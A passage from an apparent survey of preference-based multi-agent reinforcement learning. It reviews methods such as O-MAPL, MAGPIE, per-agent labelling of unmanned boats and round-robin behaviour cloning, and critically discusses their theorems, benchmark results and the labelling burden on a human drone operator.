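Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a fixed set of recordings has to include. Their setting is broader than a team with one operator, because each agent has its own reward and its own label for every pair. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, and the Nash gap measures how far a joint policy $\pi$ is from one:

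$$\text{Nash-Gap}(\pi) = \sum_{i} \left[ \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi} \right]$$

Here $V_i^{\pi}$ is agent $i$'s expected return. Each term is the most agent $i$ could gain by switching to another policy $\pi_i'$ while the other agents keep their policies $\pi_{-i}$.

Estimating the gap requires data on what happens after such a switch, which recordings of good joint play do not contain. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two small games. In each, one player picks a row and wants a high number, and the other picks a column and wants a low one.

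| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Down | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In game 1, up is always better for the row player and left is always better for the column player, so the equilibrium is up and left. In game 2 it is down and right. Suppose the dataset contains only these two combinations. Both are worth 0.5 in both games, so each comparison is equally likely to favour either one, and no amount of this data can distinguish the games. Any policy that an algorithm produces will therefore have a Nash gap of at least 0.5 in one of the games. Recordings of up and right would distinguish them, because that combination is worth 1 in game 1 and 0 in game 2.

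The dataset therefore has to cover the equilibrium and, for each agent, the ways that agent alone could depart from it, which Zhang and colleagues call unilateral coverage. They prove that this is enough to find an approximate equilibrium if rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear functions of known features. The algorithm in their proof assumes that an agent would get the highest reward the data allow by switching policy and the lowest by staying, and it picks the joint policy with the smallest resulting gap. The algorithm takes too much computation for practical use.

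Unilateral coverage requires far fewer recordings than covering every combination. If each of three drones could follow one of five flight plans, there would be 125 combinations. Unilateral coverage needs only one good combination and the 12 that differ from it in a single drone's plan, or 13 in total.

However, the two games involve opponents, whereas the three drones share one operator's reward. In theory, such a team can be treated as a single agent that chooses joint actions, and for a single agent, recordings of the best policy can be enough. The reason to include varied recordings of a cooperative team is more practical, because a reward model trained only on good flights has little basis for scoring a bad one.

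Zhang and colleagues tested this by mixing recordings from expert teams, expert teams with one weaker member, weaker teams, and teams that acted at random, while keeping the size of each dataset the same. A script chose between recordings by applying the Bradley-Terry model to their true returns. Reference is again the task in which agents tell each other where to go, and Overcooked is a cooking game in which two agents share a kitchen. Higher scores are better in both.

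| Dataset | Expert | One weaker agent | All weaker | Random | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 50% | 25% | – | 25% | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Mix-Expert | 75% | – | – | 25% | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Pure-Expert | 100% | – | – | – | −29.0 | 3.4 |

Recordings of experts alone gave the worst results in both Reference and Overcooked. In Reference, adding random play fixed this, and adding recordings with one weaker agent brought no further gain. In Overcooked, adding recordings with one weaker agent raised the score from 35 to 222, although results varied widely between runs. The mix of recordings hardly mattered in a simpler task about covering landmarks. In a chasing task that demands precise movement, the share of expert recordings mattered more than variety. The practical support for unilateral coverage therefore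 comes mostly from Overcooked.

### Spreading the reward over time

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the predicted return of each recording. Suppose a recorded flight of 120 steps has a predicted return of 12. The loss is the same whether the reward model gives 0.1 to every step or 12 to the last step and nothing to the others. But the difference is large for training the drones, because in the second case they get no guidance during the first 119 steps. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models tended to produce such reward spikes.

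Their remedy, reward regularisation, adds a penalty for sudden changes between neighbouring steps:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\alpha}{\text{Var}(\hat{r})} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \left(\hat{r}_t - \hat{r}_{t+1}\right)^2\right]$$

Here, $\hat{r}_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the variance of the predicted rewards keeps the penalty in proportion to their scale. In the example, the sum of squared changes is 0 for the even reward and 144 for the spike.

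The penalty also makes it harder for the model to rely on shortcuts. Expert teams often open with a recognisable routine. If the best drone teams always climbed before setting off, a reward model could predict the operator's choices quite well by rewarding the climb, and the trained drones would learn to climb without inspecting anything.

Regularisation improved the score in two of the four tasks, from −22.2 to −20.8 in landmark covering and from −21.9 to −18.9 in Reference. It made almost no difference in Overcooked, and in the chasing task the score was slightly higher without it (30.8 against 28.9). Smoothing probably suits preferences about things that build up gradually, such as energy use, better than preferences about events that happen within a single step, such as two drones meeting in a corridor.

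A second addition, which had a larger effect, lowers the reward for actions that the recorded teams rarely took. This keeps the policy close to situations in the reward model's training data. Without this addition, the learned reward was of little use in two tasks. In Overcooked, the agents scored 0 without it and 240 with its strongest setting. In the chasing task, the score rose from 4 to 30.

### Reward models that take in the whole recording

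Adding up the rewards of separate steps implies that each step can be judged by itself and that all steps count equally, but people may not judge a flight that way. A second pass over the same houses may annoy an operator more than the first, and one near miss can outweigh ten minutes of good flying.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, therefore replaced the plain sum with a weighted one:

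$$\hat{R}(\tau) = \sum_{t} w_t \, \hat{r}_t$$

The predicted reward $\hat{r}_t$ can now depend on what happened earlier, and the weight $w_t$ reflects how important a step was to the judgement. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, learns both from the comparisons. Kim and colleagues trained it on real people's choices in single-agent control tasks. The method solved a variety of tasks in which earlier methods failed, and the weights could be used to identify critical events in the recordings.

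In a team, the effect of an agent's action also depends on the other agents. For example, whether drone B can enter a corridor harmlessly depends on where drone A is. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach with linked transformers that capture dependence both over time and between agents. The paper reported substantial improvements in cooperative tasks and a learned reward that closely resembled one written by experts.

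Kou and colleagues got weaker results from the same model, known as MAPT. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a computer game battle, and prepared 24 datasets that mixed better and worse agents in the same team. They fitted several kinds of reward model and trained the agents on each with the same offline algorithm. MAPT led to higher scores than a simple neural network in 16 datasets, equal scores in two and lower scores in six. Training on the game's true reward led to higher scores than training on MAPT's in 19 of the 24, in one case 13.9 compared with 0.5.

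The test may have put MAPT at a disadvantage, because Kou and colleagues were comparing it with their own method on data chosen to bring out a weakness of team-level labels. But they also gave the reward models labels for individual agents, which is more information than whole-team comparisons provide. Each dataset had only 500 labelled pairs, but an operator would need weeks to watch that many comparisons of 20-minute flights.

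### Training policies without a separate reward model

When the reward model is trained first and the policy second, errors in the reward model carry over to the policy, which can end up favouring situations where the predicted reward is too high. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) skips the reward model and learns the value of the team's actions directly from the comparisons.

The method relies on a link between reward and value. Let $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ be the return that the team can expect after taking joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$, and let $V(s')$ be what it can expect from the next state onwards. The reward for the action is the difference between the two:

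$$r(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

Without discounting, if $Q$ is 5.0 and the team can expect 4.2 from the next state, the action earned a reward of 0.8. Each $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the algorithm can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with $Q$ minus the discounted value expected from the next state, and adjust $Q$ until it fits the operator's choices.

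$V$ follows from $Q$ as a kind of soft maximum:

$$V(s) = \beta \ln \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s) \, e^{Q(s, \mathbf{a})/\beta}$$

Here $\mu(\mathbf{a} \mid s)$ is the probability that the recorded teams took action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. $V$ is close to the value of the best recorded action when $\beta$ is small, and close to the average value of the recorded actions when $\beta$ is large. A large $\beta$ also keeps the resulting policy near the recorded behaviour.

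#### Splitting the value between agents

A single $Q$ for the whole team would have to cover every joint action. O-MAPL instead gives each agent its own value functions, $q_i$ and $v_i$, based on its own observations, and combines them in a weighted sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w_i \, q_i(o_i, a_i) + b$$

$V_{\text{tot}}$ has the same form. A mixing network computes the non-negative weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ from the whole team's observations and actions.

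Many methods for teams combine the agents' values in more flexible ways, but Bui and colleagues chose a simple sum because it makes the training objective concave, so it has no false peaks where training could get stuck. They prove that the objective is no longer concave with a two-layer mixing network. The guarantee applies to the agents' values, not to the parameters of the neural networks that compute them, so training can still get stuck in practice.

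#### Local-global consistency

During execution, each drone has to act alone. The separate policies should therefore add up to the best joint policy, a condition that Bui and colleagues call global-local consistency:

$$\pi_{\text{tot}}^*(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_i^*(a_i \mid s_i)$$

O-MAPL trains each agent to imitate its own actions in the recordings, with more weight on moments when the team did well. The weight is $e^{(Q_{\text{tot}} - V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}$. With $\beta$ = 1, a joint action whose value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is 1 above $V_{\text{tot}}$ has a weight of 2.7, and one that is 1 below has a weight of 0.37. Bui and colleagues prove that the policies learned this way together form the best solution for the team.

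The theorem's guarantee is limited because the proof considers only joint policies in which the agents choose independently. Suppose drones A and B reach a corridor. In half of the good recordings A enters while B waits, and in the other half B enters while A waits. If nothing in their observations shows whose turn it is, each drone learns to enter half the time, and both enter together in a quarter of cases. No other pair of independent policies imitates the recordings better, so the theorem holds even though the drones still break the operator's rule.

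All agents also receive the same weight at a given step. If agents A and B do well while agent C is idle, C's idling gets as much weight as their work, and only other recordings can correct this.

#### Results with rules and a language model as judges

Bui and colleagues noted in 2025 that there were no datasets of human preferences for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they labelled pairs of recordings themselves in two ways. In the first, they marked the recording from the better-trained team as the preferred one. In the second, they gave the language model GPT-4o a description of each recording and asked it to choose the better one. They used 2,000 pairs of recordings for each StarCraft task. The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged over all 19 tasks.

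| Method | Labels from a rule | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| O-MAPL | 35.1 | 38.5 |
| Same method, equal weights for all agents (IPL-VDN) | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| Imitation of the preferred recordings | 25.8 | 29.9 |
| Separate reward model, then training (SL-MARL) | 24.4 | 29.5 |
| Each agent learns alone (IIPL) | 22.8 | 26.6 |

With labels from the rule, O-MAPL had the highest win rate in 16 tasks, tied for first in one and came second in two. The reported spread is around 20 percentage points for most win rates, so a small gap in a single task is weak evidence, and the consistency across tasks is stronger. O-MAPL kept most of its advantage over the two-stage method with equal weights, and the mixing network added about three points. The two-stage method did no better on average than imitating the preferred recordings.

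The hardest battles remained difficult for O-MAPL, which won one of them 4.5% of the time with labels from the rule and 6.1% with labels from GPT-4o. It had the highest average return on each of three simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents. It led the next best method by 25% on a hopping robot but by only about 2% on the other two.

Labels from GPT-4o led to higher win rates than labels from the rule in nearly every task, but win rates do not measure how closely such stand-in labellers agree with real operators. The rule was also crude, because it judged recordings by which team made them, regardless of what happened in them. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs many comparisons, which would be a particular problem with human judges.

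### When the judge is also a member of the team

So far the operator has watched the team from outside, but an operator who steers drone A by hand while B and C fly themselves is judging flights that include their own actions. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to describe this situation. Its human-AI preference cooperation game has two players, a person and a software agent, who receive the same reward. Only the person knows the reward, so the agent has to learn it from the person's comparisons of their joint behaviour.

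Two quantities determine how hard the game is. Human flexibility is how many different policies the person is willing to follow. Access to the human policy is the share of training episodes in which the agent can find out what the person would do. The easiest case, which Bhambri and colleagues call specified orchestration, combines one fixed human policy with full access. The person is then a predictable part of the agent's surroundings, so the problem reduces to training a single agent.

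Full access to a real person is unrealistic because training can take millions of steps. Without it, the agent has to simulate the person's actions. In the experiments it chose them at random, so the judge compared recordings of a partnership that would never occur.

Bhambri and colleagues tested three existing single-agent algorithms on driving tasks and on simulated robots whose joints the two players share. Scripts replaced the person in both acting and judging. All three algorithms did best under specified orchestration. Performance fell when the simulated person switched between three policies, and was much worse when the agent had no access to the human policy. When the agent lost access partway through training, performance dropped sharply from then on.

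In a separate study, 20 people without special training made soup with a helper agent in a version of Overcooked. When they were free to choose how to work, ten fetched their own bowl instead of using the one the agent passed them, and all ten finished the task. Six took the agent's bowl, and only two of them finished. When participants followed a fixed plan, everyone finished, and the average time fell from 93 seconds to 46. They also reported less frustration and mental effort. Some of the time saved must come from not having to make a plan, and the study did not train an agent on the participants' own comparisons. Still, it suggests that an operator who takes over one drone would find it easier to follow an agreed plan than to work out what the other two are doing.

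## Judging each agent separately

An operator who watches three drones often has an opinion of each one. Suppose A and B inspect their pylons well while C circles over houses. A single label for the whole flight merges these opinions. If the operator labels each drone instead, training the reward model no longer requires inferring which drone caused the result. But the operator must then give more labels and make harder judgements, because what one drone should have done depends on what the others were doing.

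In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain that when one of two agents makes a helpful move and the other a harmful one, the effects cancel out, so a judge has no clear basis for rating the joint move. They therefore had a language model judge each agent's move from that agent's point of view. In one of their tasks, two agents must press two switches to unlock a door. If they share a reward, one agent can become idle and leave both switches to the other. Separate rewards give the idle agent nothing for its teammate's work. Teams trained this way, with GPT-4o as the judge, learned faster than teams with a shared reward or with simple hand-written rewards for each agent.

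### Good and poor boats

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), mostly at KAIST in South Korea, applied separate labels to unmanned boats in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning*. In their simulator, five boats defend an island against five faster intruders, which head straight for it without trying to evade. Every second, each defender turns slightly left or right, or keeps its heading. It cannot change its speed and senses other boats only within 1.5 km.

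The original reward covered winning, losing, interceptions and collisions with the island. A policy trained on it defended the island in 85.3% of runs, but in ways an operator might dislike. Kim and colleagues chose three preferences to add:

- Each boat should stay inside a set area.
- Boats should not cross each other's paths in a risky way.
- Each boat should take on one intruder.

The judge marks every boat in an episode as good or poor. The reward model then learns from each pairing of a good boat with a poor one, using the Bradley-Terry model. With $\mathcal{G}$ for the good agents, $\mathcal{P}$ for the poor ones and $\hat{r}_i$ for the predicted reward of agent $i$, the loss is

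$$L = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{P}} \ln \frac{e^{\hat{r}_i}}{e^{\hat{r}_i} + e^{\hat{r}_j}}$$

For the drones, suppose the operator marks A and B as good and C as poor, and the untrained model predicts rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The model then gives a 73% probability that A is better than C, which adds 0.31 to the loss, and a 62% probability that B is better than C, which adds 0.47, for a total of 0.79. Training raises A's reward a little and B's somewhat more, because the probability for B was lower. It lowers C's reward the most, because C appears in both pairs. If the three rewards could be adjusted directly, one gradient step of size 1 would change them to 1.27, 0.88 and −0.65 and cut the loss to 0.33.

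The formula never compares A with B, so the operator doesn't have to decide which of two good drones was better. But a flight where all three drones are good, or all three are poor, contains no pairs to compare and adds nothing to the loss. And because only differences between rewards within a flight matter, the labels cannot show whether one flight was better than another.

The reward model has three parts. A graph neural network processes the boats' relative positions, a recurrent network carries a summary from one second to the next, and a small final network turns the summary into one reward per boat at the end of the episode. Kim and colleagues chose this design over a transformer because it needs less computation during fine-tuning.

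Fine-tuning starts from the existing policy and keeps the original reward:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + \lambda \sum_{i} \gamma^T \hat{r}_i\right]$$

The first sum is the original return, the second adds up the feedback rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the feedback. Fine-tuning took 10 million time steps, a tenth of the original training. The table shows the results for each preference, which had its own reward model and fine-tuned policy.

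| | Stay inside the area | Avoid risky crossings | One boat per intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy, team labels | 99.9% | 80.6% | 84.0% |
| Prediction accuracy, agent labels | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| Preference satisfied, before and after | 67.7% → 72.4% | 38.6% → 45.0% | 51.6% → 59.9% |
| Island defended, before and after | 85.3% → 84.7% | 85.3% → 89.5% | 85.3% → 88.7% |

Labels on individual boats helped when the preference was about how boats behave towards each other or divide the work. They did not help with the preference for staying inside the area, which the model could already predict from team labels.

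Behaviour improved much less than the reward model's accuracy did. Even when the reward model was 99.3% accurate on crossings, satisfaction with crossings reached only 45%. An operator who wants to rule out crossings altogether would need a constraint or a shield.

The defence improved for two of the preferences, and Kim and colleagues attribute this to how well each preference fits the task. The feedback reward correlated positively with the original reward for crossings (0.31) and for the division of intruders (0.20), but negatively for staying inside the area (−0.22). However, they compared the fine-tuned policies only with the original one, not with a policy trained for another 10 million steps on the original reward alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra training. They also did not fine-tune with team labels, so they established the advantage of agent labels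 for prediction but not for behaviour.

Raising the weight $\lambda$ to as much as 5 increased satisfaction and left the defence about as good. At 25 and above, the boats never defended the island successfully. For the division of intruders, too much weight also reduced satisfaction. An operator could hardly guess a suitable value, partly because rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at step 300 counts for only 5% as much as the same reward at the start.

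Kim and colleagues labelled the boats with a script instead of human labellers. ChatGPT wrote the script, which applied fixed criteria. Each reward model used 10,000 episodes of up to five minutes, which would take up to 833 hours to watch in real time. The same script measured satisfaction afterwards, so the results show that the method can recover a consistent rule from labels. The study did not test whether the method can capture an operator's intuition, which was the reason for the study.

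### Ranking agents against each other

Ranking agents gives more detail than marking each one good or poor. *DPM* adds such rankings to the usual comparisons of whole recordings. According to Kou and colleagues, GPT-4o ranks the agents' actions at every time step. The abstract reports significantly better performance than earlier methods in StarCraft battles where the game itself gives little reward.

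Rankings like these give detailed credit, but they also make teammates compete with each other. If drones A and B reach a corridor together and B holds back, as the rule requires, a judge who has to say which drone contributed more may still pick A, because A reached a pylon.

*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks robots using their camera images. At each step during training, an AI model receives images from two robots and decides which one contributes more to the team. It compares each pair twice, once in each order, because such models can be biased towards the first image. The Bradley-Terry model then converts the results into a score for each robot, and the scores into shares that add up to 1. Each robot's extra reward is based on the change in its share. If drone C's share rises from 0.2 to 0.5, C gains about 0.3, and it loses the same amount if the share falls back. This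 keeps a robot from collecting extra reward just by staying ahead.

In tests with two to four simulated robots, this worked better than asking the model for a contribution score directly. The two best models, both from 2025, agreed with a hand-written measure of contribution in just over 70% of comparisons. Mistakes were most common when all the robots faced a wall, so no image showed what was happening. Only 9% of three-way comparisons were circular (A above B, B above C and C above A), compared with 25% for random answers. Policies trained in simulation got two real robots through a doorway without a collision in 16 of 25 attempts.

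Ranking agents makes sense only if they do comparable work. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* that teams whose agents have different roles don't meet this condition. In one standard test, a stationary agent announces a destination and a mobile agent travels there, so it isn't useful to ask which of them contributed more.

### Comparing an agent with itself

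Kou and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing the same agent in two recordings. For a pair of flights, the judge says which was better overall, then which one A did better in, then the same for B and C.

The researchers developed the method to address what they call the preference-behaviour mismatch, where agents trained on someone's preferences don't behave as that person preferred. They blame mixed recordings, in which the better flight includes a drone that did worse, and errors passed on from a separately trained reward model. In one StarCraft battle, they plotted the rewards predicted by MAPT, the transformer-based reward model, against the game's true rewards and found that MAPT had failed to reconstruct them.

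Their remedy trains a model on both kinds of label and uses it to score each agent in each recording. The scores become weights $\omega_i$ that add up to 1, and the policy then learns directly from the comparisons. Let $d(\pi_i, \tau_i)$ measure how far agent $i$'s policy is from what that agent did in recording $\tau$. The distance for the team is the weighted sum

$$d(\pi, \tau) = \sum_i \omega_i \, d(\pi_i, \tau_i)$$

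Apart from one tuning constant, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with $-d(\pi, \tau)$ in place of the return. Training moves the joint policy towards the preferred recording and away from the rejected one.

Suppose A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0 in the preferred flight. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so training mostly copies A and largely ignores C. In the rejected flight the scores are reversed, so C did best. The same formula would give C a weight of 0.67, and training would push C hardest away from its own good actions. Kou and colleagues therefore reverse the weights for rejected recordings, which reduces C's weight to 0.09. In the two battles where they tested this step, it raised average returns by 27% to 44%.

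The reversal protects C's good behaviour but doesn't teach C to repeat it, because training still moves every drone at least slightly away from the rejected flight. C can learn the behaviour only if it also appears in a preferred flight.

The method had the highest score among the preference-based methods in 17 of the 24 StarCraft datasets. In 19 of the 24, it also beat a standard offline algorithm trained on the game's true reward. It had an advantage in this comparison because its labels, unlike the true reward, showed which agents were worth copying. The script that produced the labels marked an agent as better whenever a better-trained policy controlled it, while a human operator would have to work this out from the recording.

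### What the labels demand of a person

The methods differ greatly in how many judgements they need. The table shows how many labels on individual drones each method needs for two 120-step flights, in addition to any label for the team.

| Method | What the judge decides | Three drones | Ten drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-team comparison | Which flight was better | 0 | 0 |
| Kou and colleagues | In which flight each drone did better | 3 | 10 |
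| Kim and colleagues | Whether each drone was good or poor in each flight | 6 | 20 |
| *DPM* | Which of two drones acted better, for every pair at every step | 720 | 10,800 |

The number of labels understates the operator's work, because judging C fairly requires knowing what C could see, what its job was at that moment, and what A and B were about to do. Lin and colleagues simplified the last requirement by telling their language model to assume that the teammates would act in the best way for the team. This keeps an agent from earning credit by making up for a lazy partner. But the model would also mark down a drone for covering for a teammate whose battery had failed, even though an operator would want the drone to do that.

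Simple rules for judging an agent can be wrong too. In another of their tasks, one agent clears rubble so that the other can reach injured people. Their hand-written rule for ranking moves always favoured clearing blocked passages first, even when removing harmless rubble on the way would have saved a return trip. Agents trained with the rule learned slightly more slowly than agents trained with GPT-4o's judgements, which had no such fixed order.

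Occasional mistakes matter less if the judge answers the same question several times. Lin and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in the switch task. Training failed with one label per question, but with four, some of the trained policies were useful. These errors were random, however, and repeating a question does not correct a mistake the judge makes every time. When Kim and colleagues randomly made 10% of the boat labels wrong, prediction accuracy on crossings fell from 99.3% to 95.0%.

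Some researchers avoid the extra labels. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) uses one comparison of two complete team recordings to train every agent in a team of language models.

### One expert for each agent

Another way to reduce the burden is to divide it. Mu and colleagues give each agent its own expert, who compares pairs of recordings and judges only that agent's contribution. Their method, MAGPIE, fits a separate reward model to each expert's choices and adds up the results:

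$$\hat{r}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i \hat{r}_i(s, \mathbf{a})$$

A standard algorithm then trains the team on this sum; Mu and colleagues used QMIX. They call the summing step monotonic aggregation, because the team's reward goes up whenever one agent's reward goes up and the others stay the same. A product lacks this property, since two negative rewards multiply to a positive one, and replacing the sum with a product harmed learning in their tests.

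#### The equilibrium theorems

The first theorem concerns an idealised procedure:

1. Start with any joint policy.
2. Pick one agent and an alternative policy for it, while the other agents keep theirs.
3. Show that agent's expert a recording with the current policy and one with the alternative, and adopt the alternative if the expert prefers it.
4. Repeat for all agents and all alternatives until no expert prefers any change.

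The proof assumes that an expert prefers a change exactly when it raises the team's expected return, so every accepted change improves the team. Because the number of policies is finite, the procedure must eventually stop. It stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the team's return by changing only its own policy.

Mu and colleagues describe this theorem as a proof of principle, since it requires infinitely long recordings and a question about every alternative policy.

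The second theorem is closer to the practical method. It states that any joint policy that maximises the sum of the experts' rewards is a Nash equilibrium for the team's true reward. It assumes that the reward models are learned perfectly and that a change one expert prefers never harms the other agents more than it benefits that expert's own agent.

A later theorem allows for errors. If each reward model is wrong by at most $\epsilon_r$ per step, then no agent can gain more than

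$$\epsilon = \frac{2 n \epsilon_r}{1 - \gamma}$$

by changing its policy alone, where $n$ is the number of agents. For three drones, a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the limit is 6. If each drone's reward is between 0 and 1 per step, the highest possible return is 300, so the limit is 2% of that. Here the gain is measured by the sum of the experts' rewards. The theorem does not show that the sum represents what the operator wants.

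The central assumption also weakens the case for separate experts, each of whom is supposed to need to watch only one agent. An expert who can always tell whether a change to C helps the team must understand the whole team, and could probably have judged the whole flight.

#### The production line

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on three standard tasks and on a simulated production line for mobile phones. The line has three stages: mounting components on circuit boards, assembly and testing. A separate agent runs each stage and chooses a low, medium or high speed. Work arrives at random, and higher speeds use more energy. If one stage runs too fast, the queue at the next one overflows. The true reward adds 0.5 for each finished phone and subtracts 1 for each item that overflows and 0.02 for each unit of energy.

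The experts were rules, one for each stage. The rule for the first stage was based on that stage's output, the output of the whole line, the stage's energy use, and any overflow there or at assembly. The assembly rule likewise included overflow at testing, and the testing rule was based on finished phones and the queue at testing.

MAGPIE performed about as well as QMIX trained on the true reward, whether the experts compared recordings of 5, 10 or 20 steps. It also performed about as well as QMIX in a landmark task with three to six agents. In each round of feedback, every expert compared 300 pairs of recordings, which would take a person two and a half hours at half a minute per pair.

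These rules already accounted for effects on the next stage and on finished output. The test therefore shows that MAGPIE can combine well-designed judgements, but it provides little evidence about experts who care only about their own stage.

MAGPIE also beat two methods that learn from team labels, but the comparison favored MAGPIE. Whenever the experts disagreed about a pair of recordings, Mu and colleagues gave the competing methods a random team label, to imitate a person overwhelmed by information. Three experts who chose independently would agree on only one pair in four, so three-quarters of the team labels would be random. A real operator who saw one drone improve and another get worse would often still have a clear preference.

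### A stable team can still be a poor one

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its policy alone, but the team may still be able to improve if two agents change together. Suppose drones A and B can divide the town into north and south or into east and west. If they use different divisions, they inspect many of the same pylons twice.

| Plans of A and B | Team's true score | Sum of the experts' rewards |
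|---|---|---|
| Both north–south | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| One of each | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both east–west | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If both drones start with the north–south division, A's and B's experts will each reject a switch to east–west because it lowers the team's score from 0.6 to 0.3. The step-by-step procedure stops there, although a score of 0.9 was possible.

Maximising the sum of rewards does not necessarily help. In the table, whenever one drone changes its plan, the true score and the sum move in the same direction, as the theorems require. But the sum is highest for the north–south division, so an algorithm that maximised it perfectly would select the worse of the two equilibria without violating the theorems. An operator who compared complete flights could say that the east–west flight was better. Labels on individual agents therefore work best alongside labels on the team, as Kou and colleagues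 use them. Kim and colleagues get a similar safeguard by keeping the original reward.

### When experts want incompatible things

Experts assigned to different agents may have good reasons to disagree. Suppose A's expert wants A to skip the far side of the river to save battery. B then has to cover it, and B's expert objects. If the change raises A's reward by 0.3 and lowers B's by 0.5, their total reward falls by 0.2. This violates the assumption that one agent's gain always outweighs the others' losses, so the guarantee no longer applies.

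Mu and colleagues consider such cases rare in cooperative teams, because an expert who values teamwork would not prefer a change that badly hurts a teammate. As a precaution, they penalise the reward models during training whenever an expert prefers a recording with the lower summed reward, which pushes the models towards agreement. Removing the penalty made training only slightly less stable, as one would expect when the experts' rules already took the team into account. If experts really disagreed, the penalty would change the learned rewards without either expert learning that their preferences conflicted.

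Adding up the rewards also settles conflicts in a way that nobody chose, because comparisons don't put different experts' rewards on a common scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, if an expert picks one recording over another 95% of the time, the reward gap between them is 3. If the expert picks it 73% of the time, the gap is 1. A's expert could count three times as much as B's just by being more consistent, even if the matter is more important for B. The theorem on errors assumes the same scale for every expert, so it doesn't cover this problem.

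In a control room, it is the operator's job to decide how much each expert's wishes should count. Rescaling the reward models and giving each one an explicit weight would at least make that decision visible. The operator could then raise B's weight, or look at the flights the experts disagree about and choose between them. Xia and Herrmann avoid the conflict by having one person set the team's preference and deriving the individual ones through training. But this loses the separate experts' knowledge of each agent's job, which the person in charge of the team may not have.

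## Demonstrations, corrections and instructions in words

A label marks a drone's behaviour as good or poor but does not show what the drone should have done instead. An operator can show this by steering the drone, but one person cannot properly steer several at once. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *R2BC* when they used two game controllers to demonstrate tasks for three small wheeled robots. The demonstrator often attended to only one or two robots, or laid the controllers on a flat surface and pushed the sticks with both hands.

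### One agent at a time

Their alternative, round-robin behaviour cloning (R2BC), lets the operator demonstrate for one agent at a time. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded actions and needs no reward. For the three drones it would work as follows:

1. The operator steers drone A for a whole flight while B and C follow their current policies. These are untrained at first, so B and C fly erratically.
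2. The algorithm records what A observed and what the operator made it do.
3. The operator steers B on the next flight, then C, then A again.
4. After a set number of flights, the algorithm retrains each drone's policy on that drone's own recordings.

Training makes the squared difference between the policy's actions and the operator's as small as possible:

$$L(\theta_i) = \sum_{(o_i, a_i) \in \mathcal{D}_i} \lVert \pi_{\theta_i}(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

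Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains the observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$ from the flights in which the operator steered agent $i$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of that agent's policy.

Mattson and colleagues first tested R2BC on four simulated tasks, with a trained policy in place of a person. They compared it with cloning from well-coordinated demonstrations of the whole team, which no single person could give. R2BC did as well or better on all four tasks. The researchers argue that coordinated demonstrations contain too few mistakes for the cloned policies to learn how to recover from them, whereas an operator who steers one agent while a teammate wanders into its path has to show how to recover. Results became unreliable when the teammates stood still or moved at random instead of learning along the way.

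For the tests on real robots, members of the research team used a simulator to give 240 demonstrations per task for each method. In a navigation task, R2BC scored 3.25 times as high as cloning from one person's attempt to steer all three robots. In a task where the robots push a block together, it scored 5.9 times as high. *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* (Mattson, 2026) describes the gain as more than threefold over several single-operator baselines, but the robot tests had only one such baseline. Each figure comes from five starting positions, and the gain was statistically significant in block pushing (p = 0.013) but not in navigation (p = 0.077).

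The comparison also changed both the demonstration method and the network design. The baseline used one central network that received the full state, while R2BC gave each robot its own network and only local observations. In a similar simulated pushing task, replacing the central network with separate ones significantly improved the results even with the same demonstrations. Some of the 5.9-fold gain may therefore not be due to how the person demonstrated.

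Mattson names two weaknesses. The first is that the method relies on consistent demonstrations. If the operator sometimes steers drone A 30 degrees left of a church tower and sometimes 30 degrees right, the action with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which sends the drone straight into the tower. The second is drift into unfamiliar states, known as covariate shift. A small error takes the drone somewhere no demonstration covered, where its policy is likely to make a larger error. R2BC reduces but does not eliminate this drift by having the operator demonstrate in situations the current team actually gets into.

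#### Demonstrations as a starting point

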